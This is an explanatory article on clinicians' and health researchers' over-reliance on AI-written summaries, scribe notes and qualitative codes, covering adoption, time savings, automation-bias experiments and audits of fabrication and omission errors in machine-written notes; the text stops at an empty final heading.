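# Over-reliance on machine-written summaries and codes in clinical care and research

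## What machine-written summaries and codes are, and who uses them

A machine-written summary is a short account of a longer record, generated by a language model, a computer system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to an input. In medicine, the record is usually a recording of a consultation or the notes already in a patient's chart. In health research, it is often an interview transcript, and researchers also ask models for codes, which are short labels that mark what each passage is about. A person is supposed to read the output, correct it and take responsibility for it. Over-reliance begins when that person accepts an error they had the means to find.

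The practice is recent. ChatGPT, which introduced language models to a wide public, appeared in late 2022. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or other content) in 2025, more than double the 2024 share.

### What clinicians receive

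The most common clinical tool is the ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Speech recognition is older, but Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, distinguish scribes from dictation software, which transcribes what a clinician deliberately says to it. A scribe records the whole conversation, including small talk and interruptions, but includes only part of it in the draft. The software therefore makes the first selection of what goes in the note, a selection that a dictating doctor makes by choosing what to say.

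A chart summary condenses the notes, letters and results in a patient's record into a page for a clinician about to see the patient or a nurse taking over at shift change. A hospital-course summary covers one admission from arrival to discharge. It usually forms the core of the discharge summary, the document that goes with the patient to whoever provides care next. Models also draft replies to messages patients send through online portals.

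Data abstraction means pulling single facts out of free text, such as the stage of a tumour or the date of an operation, to fill the tables of a disease registry or a study. This turns clinical records into research data, and Haimovich and Fazel warn that an error in the source note can reappear in billing, audit and research datasets.

No single standard of quality fits all of these. In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) point out that a summary of a radiology report has to keep the site and size of each finding, while an oncology discharge summary has to keep the tumour stage, the operation, the chemotherapy and the molecular markers. Readers therefore need to know what a summary is for to judge whether an omission is sensible or dangerous.

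### One consultation, from recording to signature

Suppose a woman in England sees her GP (family doctor) about a painful knee. Under *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, guidance from NHS England, which runs the English health service, the GP should tell her at the start that an AI scribe is in use, and she can refuse it. She does not mind. Over ten minutes she describes the knee, mentions that she stopped her blood-pressure tablets in March because they made her cough, and says her sister once had a clot in the leg.

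Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript. A further step, called diarization, assigns each stretch of speech to a speaker. The software must already choose between interpretations at this stage, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound much alike and a relative may answer for the patient.

A language model then turns the transcript into a note, often following a template with headings such as history, examination and plan. Most of the choices about what to include and where to put it happen at this step. The tablets may go under medication, go into the history, or be left out. The sister's clot may be treated as family history or as small talk. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* distinguishes extractive summaries, which take their content directly from the transcript, from abstractive ones, which combine information into new text. An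 abstractive sentence may not match any single line in the transcript, so it takes longer to check.

Some products also link terms in the note to clinical codes, draft a referral letter or suggest a follow-up appointment. Ekstrom (2026) stresses in *Beyond Time Saved* that the effects of every earlier stage compound in the note, so a wrong speaker label early on can lead to a wrong statement in a tidy paragraph.

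The GP reads the draft, edits it and signs. Haimovich and Fazel list what a clinician must verify before signing: medicines and doses, allergies, negation (whether the patient has the symptom or denies it), laterality (left knee or right), and the assessment and plan. How much else the GP can check probably depends on the product, since NHS England gives buyers a list of questions for suppliers, including whether users can see and correct the transcript, review the generated codes, and control what the software writes into other systems.

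A summary may become harder to check after a professional signs it off. NHS England allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript at that point, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. There are good privacy reasons for this, but a doctor who wonders a year later whether the woman really stopped her tablets may have only the note, the GP's memory and the patient to go by.

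### How a language model writes a summary

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is the transcript or chart and an instruction, such as to summarise it under given headings. The model uses this input to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete.

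The model learns the probabilities in training. Developers adjust it on a very large amount of text until it assigns high probability to the token that actually came next, then train it further to follow instructions. Because the input includes the transcript, the patient's words strongly affect the output, and a good model will usually follow the conversation closely. But the model generates likely text without comparing the finished sentence with the recording, although a developer can add that comparison as a separate step.

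The model's fluency comes from the same training, so it is not a sign of accuracy. The model can write "takes ramipril 5 mg daily" or "stopped ramipril in March" equally well, whichever is true. Good prose is an almost useless guide to the accuracy of a machine-written summary, although readers are used to judging human writers partly by their prose, since a muddled paragraph often comes from a muddled or tired author. Haimovich and Fazel note that a fluent summary may leave out an allergy or an earlier treatment that failed.

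Published testing is still limited. In a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, cited by Khoruzhaya and colleagues, only two studies tested a model on data from outside the institutions or populations that supplied its development data, and only one analysed the risks to patients.

### Codes, codebooks and themes

The word "code" has two meanings in health care, and they are easy to confuse because software now suggests both kinds of code. A diagnosis or billing code is an entry in a fixed, published classification, such as the International Classification of Diseases. It identifies an illness or a service for statisticians and insurers, and a trained coder can check it against the classification.

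Qualitative research uses a different kind of code. It studies experiences and meanings through words, mostly from interviews, focus groups and documents. Researchers attach short labels, called codes, to passages to mark what they are about or what they mean. They choose the codes for each study and list them in a codebook, with rules for applying them. From the coded passages they build themes, which are patterns of meaning that run across the material.

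In deductive coding, researchers choose their codes before they begin, taking them from a theory or an earlier study. In inductive coding, they develop the codes from the data as they read. A model given a finished codebook sorts passages under codes that people have written, while a model without one also generates the codes.

### One interview, from transcript to theme

In an imaginary study of why people with diabetes skip insulin, one participant says she waits until her daughter has left for school because the girl "doesn't need to see the needles". The researcher loads the transcript into an analysis program and asks for a summary to get a first sense of the interview. The summary is the model's first selection from the transcript, and it may leave out the remark about the needles.

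Next the researcher asks for codes. The model might label the passage "timing of injections", which records what the woman mentioned, or "shielding a child", which interprets why she mentioned it. The researcher can accept, rename or reject the label, and checking it is fairly easy because the passage appears beside it. Passages the model did not label are harder to notice. The software can then apply the agreed codes to the other interviews and group them into candidate themes, perhaps "treatment as something to hide". To check a theme, the researcher must reread the passages under it and look for others that contradict it. Scholars disagree over whether a machine can take this interpretive step.

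Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (2026), reviewed 42 studies and found that researchers used models mostly for familiarisation (the first reading), coding and theme development. Versions of ChatGPT made up nearly two thirds of the models in those studies. The review also lists automatic coding and summary themes among the AI features of the established analysis programs NVivo, ATLAS.ti and MAXQDA.

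The programs are changing quickly. Lumivero (2025), which makes NVivo, reports in an article updated in October 2026 that it launched NVivo AI Cloud that September. In this version, the researcher supplies the context and research questions, and the AI suggests actions that the researcher must approve one by one. In 2026, ATLAS.ti added a way to connect outside AI assistants to a project.

### How many people use them, and how much time they save

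The best adoption figures come from the United States. Richwine and colleagues used a survey sent to hospitals between April and October 2025, and the American Medical Association surveyed individual doctors in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The two surveys' categories do not match exactly.

| Output | Hospitals using it, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | Physicians using it, early 2026 (American Medical Association) |
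|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 73% (ambient documentation) | 28% (visit notes, medical charts or billing codes) |
| Billing codes | 45% | included in the row above |
| Patient-portal messages | 42% | 19% |
| Discharge documents | 34% (discharge summaries) | 30% (discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes) |
| Chart summaries | 33% for nursing handoff, 26% for transfer of care | 28% |

The gap in the top row comes mostly from how use is counted. A hospital counts as a user even if only some of its doctors have the tool, so the share of notes that involve it is likely to be far from 73%. The association's headline figure of 81% of physicians covers "awareness or use"; 72% had brought at least one application into their practice.

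Use is more uneven elsewhere. *Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British GPs, found that 14% used a scribe and another 39% meant to start soon. In polls of Australian GPs, use rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025 (Wisbey, 2025, *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year*). *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* reported that use in one deployment rose from 2.7% of outpatient consultations to about 31% over the 16 months to December 2025. Given this growth, all of these figures are probably too low for late 2026.

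AI scribes are sold mainly on saving time. When NHS England opened a national registry of suppliers in January 2026, it said the tools could save two to three minutes per consultation (*NHS backs AI notetaking free up more face to face care*, 2026). The largest study in the field found a smaller saving. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres and compared changes among the 1,809 who received access to a scribe with changes among those who did not over the same period. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, access was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation, or one minute per visit if visits last half an hour, and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

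In the study, "adoption" meant having access to the tool, whether or not the clinician used it. Clinicians who used it in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation. However, clinicians at four of the five sites had opted in, so the adopters may have differed from their colleagues to begin with. The unadjusted averages are also less favorable than the headline result. Documentation time fell by about seven minutes among adopters and rose by about seven among everyone else, so roughly half of that gap comes from the comparison group getting slower.

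Randomised trials, which deal better with self-selection, suggest that the time saved depends on the product. Haimovich and Fazel describe a trial by Lukac and colleagues with 238 physicians, in which the scribe Nabla cut time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot produced no significant reduction. In a smaller trial by Afshar and colleagues, with 66 practitioners, a scribe saved about 22 minutes of note-writing a day. Ekstrom cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, though the research was generally of low quality.

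For research, the evidence is thinner and the claims are larger. Some of the studies that Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues reviewed reported analyses up to 97% faster than human-led ones, but that figure is a best case, not an average. In Lumivero's 2026 survey, 57% of researchers used AI regularly or occasionally, and 61% said they checked its output against the source data by hand. Lumivero sells such software, so its survey is a rough guide at best.

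### The draft-and-approve workflow

In both settings, the machine writes a draft and a person approves it. That review now affects how some products are regulated. In July 2026, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the UK medicines and devices regulator, confirmed that some products are not regulated as medical devices if they are intended solely to transcribe and summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes "for review by a clinician". Earlier NHS England guidance had treated summarising with generative AI as likely to make a product a medical device. Other safety requirements still apply, and under the letter users are responsible for reviewing, validating and approving the output before anyone relies on it for patient care.

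Reviewers differ a good deal in how well they know the source material. A GP who signs a scribe's note took part in the conversation about an hour earlier and remembers at least some of it. A doctor who opens a chart summary has often not read the chart, because the summary is meant to save them from reading it. A qualitative researcher usually still has every transcript, but there may be forty, and a colleague may have done the interviews.

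A machine-written draft saves time only if reading and correcting it takes less time than writing the text from scratch. A reviewer who compares every sentence with the source loses much of the time saved.

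## What counts as over-reliance

Anyone who saves time with a machine-written draft relies on it to some extent, but they over-rely on it when they accept an error they had the means to find. For example, a GP over-relies on her AI scribe if she signs a note that lists blood-pressure tablets as current when the patient had told her an hour earlier about stopping them. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting or redoing a correct output.

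In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that over-reliance is something a person does, regardless of how they feel about the system. Their definition is a little wider because it also covers leaving a machine to make a decision that a person should make.

### Two hundred drafts

A draft is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or doesn't, so there are four possible cases. Suppose a reviewer goes through 200 drafts, and 20 of them contain an error that matters.

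| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 180 right drafts | 174 (appropriate reliance) | 6 (under-reliance) |
| 20 wrong drafts | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 (appropriate rejection) |

The reviewer accepts 186 of the 200 drafts, or 93%. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer accepts, which is 12 of 20, or 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right drafts that the reviewer rejects, which is 6 of 180, or 3.3%. If every rejected draft ends up correct, 12 of the 200 final documents are wrong, or 6%.

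A hospital can usually get only the acceptance rate from its software logs, and that rate is a poor guide to the other figures. A reviewer who accepted 168 of the right drafts and 18 of the wrong ones would have the same 93% acceptance rate, but an over-reliance rate of 90%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes a similar point about override rates. Clinicians who almost never override a system may be accepting everything uncritically, but it may also be that the model is accurate, the cases are simple or the workflow gives them no chance to disagree.

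Whether the tool does harm is a separate question that depends on what the same person would have done without it. Suppose they make an error in 8% of the documents they write unaided, or 16 in 200. When reviewing the machine's drafts, they let through 12 errors, which is fewer than they would make alone, even though they missed most of the machine's errors. If they signed every draft unchanged, 20 documents would be wrong and the tool would do net harm. The tool would break even at 16 missed errors, an over-reliance rate of 80%.

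If a more accurate tool produced only four wrong drafts in 200, a reviewer who signed every draft would have an over-reliance rate of 100% and a final error rate of 2%. These rates weight all errors equally, even though 12 wrong doses would be worse than 16 clumsy descriptions of a knee.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using an AI chatbot. Accuracy rose overall, with 65 students improving and 26 getting worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could apparently tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but not whether it had made their answers more accurate.

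### Origins in aviation

Researchers studied over-reliance on automation in cockpits long before language models existed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who contrasted misuse of automation (relying on it too much) with disuse (relying on it too little). In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft for automation bias, in which a pilot relies on an alert instead of checking the instruments. They described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

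This research distinguished two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. (The word is easy to confuse with an omission in a summary, which is a gap in the output itself.)

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simulated flying task that required them to respond to 100 events. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could err and that their other instruments were always accurate, so they could have found every error.

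Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. But they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The aid was right often enough that its benefits outweighed the high rate of over-reliance, much as in the 200 drafts.

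### Trust, bias, inattention and lost skill

Trust is an attitude, and people do not always act on it. Skitka's students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Raees and Papangelis note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, that someone may also have to rely on a system they distrust. A survey of clinicians' trust in a scribe therefore cannot measure over-reliance.

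Automation bias is a tendency, and over-reliance is one possible result of it. A doctor who strongly tends to follow the machine does not over-rely on it on a day when every draft is right, and an exhausted doctor may sign a wrong note without having that tendency. People can also be misled without a machine. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

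Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for inattention during routine monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people are especially prone to it when the system is highly reliable. A clinician who has signed a hundred good machine-written notes may skim the next one. If that note is wrong, complacency helps explain the over-reliance but is not the same thing.

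Deskilling is a decline in what a person can do without the tool. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. In procedures done without AI, they found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of cases before their centres introduced AI detection and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. Whatever the cause, the endoscopists were not over-relying on AI output, because they had none in these procedures.

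Delegation is justified when good evidence shows that people can do a task at least as well with less work. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the workload of reading mammograms (breast X-rays) by 44% and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The radiologists relied on the software a good deal, but they over-relied on it only when it was wrong and they could have known it was.

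### Hard cases

If a doctor signs a note without reading it and every word is right, the case counts as appropriate reliance under the four-case table, which seems too generous. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that measures based on outcomes cannot separate rational reliance from blind compliance. It is probably best to keep the definition but call signing without reading an unsafe practice, because the doctor would have missed any error in the note. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much people verify, and regard heavy reliance with little checking as a possible warning sign even when the usual measures look good.

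Accepting a wrong output is not over-reliance if the reviewer could not have known it was wrong. For example, a nurse may receive a handover summary that leaves out an allergy and have no access to the chart. The fault then lies with whoever gave her the summary without its source.

Even a clinician with full access cannot see some failures. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone tested it independently. In a test across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of cases. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could see how often it missed cases.

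Being able to find an error is also a matter of degree. A doctor with four minutes and a chart of 300 documents could find the mistake in principle, but would rarely have time to. Any study that reports an over-reliance rate should therefore state what material its reviewers had and how long they had to read it.

A busy clinician who checks every dose, allergy and diagnosis but skims the rest is harder to judge. She will eventually sign a note with the wrong start date for a patient's knee pain, which is over-reliance by the definition. Her policy may still be right, because if reading the low-risk parts takes a minute per note and one note in 50 has an error there, she would spend an average of 50 minutes finding each error, time she could have spent with patients.

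People do seem to weigh effort against stakes in this way. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer is clearly worth the effort, as with an email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. A single act of over-reliance can therefore come from a reasonable policy, and the clinician is not automatically to blame. But the policy catches errors only in what the clinician checks, and checking the doses in a draft does not reveal a medicine that the draft leaves out.

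### Measuring reliance on a draft

Most experiments measure reliance in a way that does not fit draft review. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the strict version of the scheme, which Schemmer and colleagues devised. A person over-relies if they switch from a correct answer to wrong advice, while a switch from a wrong answer to correct advice counts as correct reliance on the AI.

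People who review a machine-written draft don't give their own answer before seeing it, so researchers lack the evidence to tell whether the draft changed their minds. Seeing the draft first may also make people more likely to defer to it. In an experiment that Columbia DBMI describes in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

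The missing first answer matters most when the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone. For example, the GP may also have heard "fifty" when the patient said "fifteen". Under the simplest scheme, her acceptance of the draft still counts as over-reliance, while Schemmer's scheme leaves the case unclassified because she and the machine agreed. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines over-reliance counterfactually, as trusting advice that is worse than the answer the user would have reached alone. By that definition, the GP has not over-relied. The counterfactual definition is better for judging whether the tool made things worse, but the simplest one is more useful for safety, because the patient gets the wrong dose whether or not the GP would have made the mistake alone.

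A user may also accept one claim in a draft and reject the next, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, so a single accept-or-reject score leaves out most of the user's decisions. Suppose a note has 30 statements, two of them wrong, and a clinician corrects one and signs. She has accepted a wrong output if researchers count notes, but caught half the errors if they count statements. An over-reliance rate means little until a researcher has fixed the unit and decided how serious an error must be to count. With qualitative codes, researchers may also dispute whether a code is wrong, because two careful researchers may label the same passage differently.

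### Two experiments with wrong advice

The best-known estimate of automation bias in medicine comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI system had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

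| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the field, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. Even they gave the wrong category 54.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion. Their over-reliance rate was at most that high, since some may have chosen a different wrong category from the one suggested. All three groups also rejected a correct suggestion in roughly a fifth of cases, so the same people over-relied and under-relied in one sitting.

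There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the drop. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read anyway. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that experts are susceptible to over-reliance, but only weak evidence of how often it happens in a clinic.

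Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the model's unmodified recommendations. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

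Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

These averages probably understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because three of the six cases had no planted error and only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial had no group without AI and no untrained physicians, so it cannot show that the tool did net harm or that the training was useless. It shows only that training did not prevent the effect.

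GPT-4o is now an old model. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained to use AI worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Those who also saw ratings of the advice's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone. Everyone received the planted errors, so the trial did not measure how much the errors lowered scores.

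### From diagnoses to summaries

A diagnosis is a judgement, while most statements in a summary report what a record contains. Sánchez suggests that checking a fluent diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. But a reviewer needs only the right line of the transcript to check whether a patient stopped a medicine. For this reason, people should catch more errors in summaries than the diagnostic trials suggest.

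Other differences suggest that over-reliance could be worse in practice than in the experiments. The physicians in Pakistan only had to diagnose, while a clinician often reviews a draft between patients. Dratsch's radiologists had the image in front of them, but the reader of a chart summary may never open the chart. The experiments also had planted errors in 30% to 50% of test cases. If errors in real drafts are much rarer, reviewers have less reason to stay alert, and a wrong sentence may appear among dozens of correct ones. Only direct studies of draft review can show which differences matter more.

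Both experiments also tested wrong advice, whereas a summary can mislead by leaving something out. The closest evidence from imaging is an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The images still showed those cancers, but a reader whose summary leaves out an allergy has to look in another document to find it.

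## How summaries go wrong: invention, omission and changed emphasis

A summary is faithful to its source record if the record supports every statement in it, it covers whatever matters for its purpose, and each point keeps the certainty, timing and weight it had in the record. The woman with the painful knee, for example, had stopped her blood-pressure tablets in March. If her note describes a knee examination that never took place, it contains a fabrication, which many writers call a hallucination. If it leaves out the tablets, it contains an omission. The note could also mention the tablets but still mislead the next reader, by saying that she "may have" stopped them or that she stopped them this week.

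### Documented cases

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had an examination section that presented the patient's description of their rash as the clinician's observation.

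In other notes, the software invented details where the recording was inaudible. One note replaced a patient's name with "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Another, from a consultation about chest pain, recorded an aspirin allergy in place of the patient's answer to a question about allergies. A doctor who later believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

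One AI scribe often dropped the diagnosis. When a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, the note included the resulting advice but no diagnosis. Chart summaries have similar gaps. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes mentioned it.

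Another physician in that study noticed that a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves, was severe in the notes from a cardiology visit but moderate in the summary. The article's discussion gives the reverse, but the physician's own comment is probably the better evidence. Either error could lead to the wrong treatment, because doctors often consider replacing the valve when the narrowing is severe.

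Summaries also turn plans and possibilities into facts. In the scribe notes, a heart tracing that the patient still had to book was recorded as done in clinic that day, and a choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two prescriptions. People do this too, and the clearest case of a tentative diagnosis made definite comes from a clinician's own note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared that note with its transcript. The doctor had said "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise), but the note recorded a firm diagnosis.

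Summaries can also get the timing of events wrong. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for one-sentence summaries of patients arriving in emergency. In early attempts, the model attributed events from before the visit to the visit itself, so a reader could have mistaken an old result for a new one. The researchers then added example sentences written by physicians to the prompt.

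A change in emphasis can mislead even when every word is accurate. One clinician gave sudden weight gain as a reason to seek help urgently, but the scribe attached it to the instruction to book a routine appointment. Irrelevant detail also distorts emphasis, though less dangerously. A physician in the chart-summary study complained that a summary for a patient having a colonoscopy listed her bunions and chicken pox.

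### Error rates and what they count

Fox and colleagues counted the scribes' errors by having a language model, Claude Opus 5, search every note twelve times. It flagged 13,678 possible errors, and a filter removed the less important ones, leaving 5,898. Two models from different companies then reviewed each of these with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This process confirmed 618 findings, including some duplicates, in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

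Rates for the individual products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%. None of the products had access to a patient record, which might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. However, they used none of the company's commercial products in the measurements, and they published their prompts and findings. In blind checks, a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the two also upheld all 13 of the rejected findings mixed in with them, so either the process was strict enough to reject valid findings or the clinicians tended to agree with whatever they saw. The consultations involved actors, simulations or scripts, so the figure can't be taken as the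 rate in everyday practice.

In August and September 2024, Kahl and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries written by a tool built into the health record. The researchers counted 71 positive remarks, 46 about missing information, 20 about confusing content and 5 about fabricated or wrong information. They did not check each summary against the chart, so these counts reflect only what the physicians noticed and chose to mention, and are not error rates.

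The tool also used an old model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. Twenty-seven comments were about technical limits of this kind. Some of the missing information may never have reached the model, although in the transplant case it did.

In most published audits of scribes, omissions are the most common error. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro (2025) had medical residents read scripts of 11 real consultations aloud to two commercial products. Of the 44 notes, 31 contained errors, with 127 errors in total. Fox et al. compare their census with this audit and with others by Anderson et al., Kernberg et al. and Taylor et al.

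| Audit | What it covered | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 working from transcripts | 86.3% of errors |
| Biro | Two scribes, 44 notes | 83% of one product's errors, 54% of the other's |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes, 14 simulated consultations | 76.3% of errors |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes, 565 notes | 23.1% of confirmed findings; present in 15.4% of notes |
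| Taylor and colleagues | 356 real notes, checked by the physicians responsible for them | Present in 18% of notes |

### Why the published rates differ

Part of the spread comes from the products. Biro's two scribes differ by 29 points although the same people reviewed both.

The hallucination rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. Asgari and colleagues, whom both Kahl and Fox cite, found hallucinations in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in 450 machine-written notes. That is about 191 sentences, or 0.42 per note. If no note had more than one such sentence, 42% of the notes would contain a hallucination.

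Fox and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the reviewer's standard. They had the same model review the same suspected errors in 115 of their notes under a lenient instruction, which was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The strict process had confirmed an error in 27.8% of these notes, and the lenient review raised this to 96.5%. Changing the model also raised the figure, with a model from another company confirming an error in 54.8% under the strict instruction.

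The strict standard probably explains why omissions make up so little of the census. A reviewer can check a suspected wrong dose against the transcript, but can nearly always argue that a missing fact did not need to be in the note. The process confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications and only 6.1% of suspected omissions. It also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, even under a heading where readers would not expect it. Two audits give similar results when both measure the share of notes with at least one omission (15.4% and 18%).

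An automated score can also measure something that hardly matters. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues work for a company that makes a cancer-care app. For *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), they had a model rate 103 of the app's summaries. When they read the ones that got low marks for completeness, they found that these had lost marks mainly because they did not repeat the patient's name after the first sentence.

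Despite these differences, the census supports the modest claim that reviewers confirmed an error in more than a quarter of the notes, even though they had been told to dismiss whatever they could.

### The human baseline

These figures do not show that machine-written notes are worse than the notes they replace, because the census had no clinicians' notes to compare them with. In their second study, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were again the most common problem.

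The test was whether facts in the transcript appeared in the note. That is stricter than good clinical practice, since a clinician may leave out a detail on purpose. It also differs from the test behind the 31.3%, so comparing the two results doesn't show that machines are three times as reliable.

Studies that directly compare AI and human notes have had mixed results. In a study by Reddy and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite, thirty blinded raters compared notes from eleven AI scribes with notes from eighteen people on five primary-care cases. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality.

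Golchini and colleagues' results for the one-sentence summaries were more favourable to machines. Emergency physicians compared 99 pairs without knowing which sentence GPT-4o had written. They preferred the model's in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's 56.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.4% to 66.7%), so the preference could be due to chance. The ratings on a five-point scale favoured the model more clearly, averaging 4.18 against 3.40 for accuracy and 3.69 against 3.25 for completeness.

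However, the raters judged both sentences against the notes the researchers had given the model. The physician who wrote the original had probably also talked to the patient, so a true detail learned at the bedside may have looked like an error. The task may also matter, because condensing thousands of words of old notes under time pressure is harder for a doctor than recording a conversation they have just had.

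### Why an omission is hard to see

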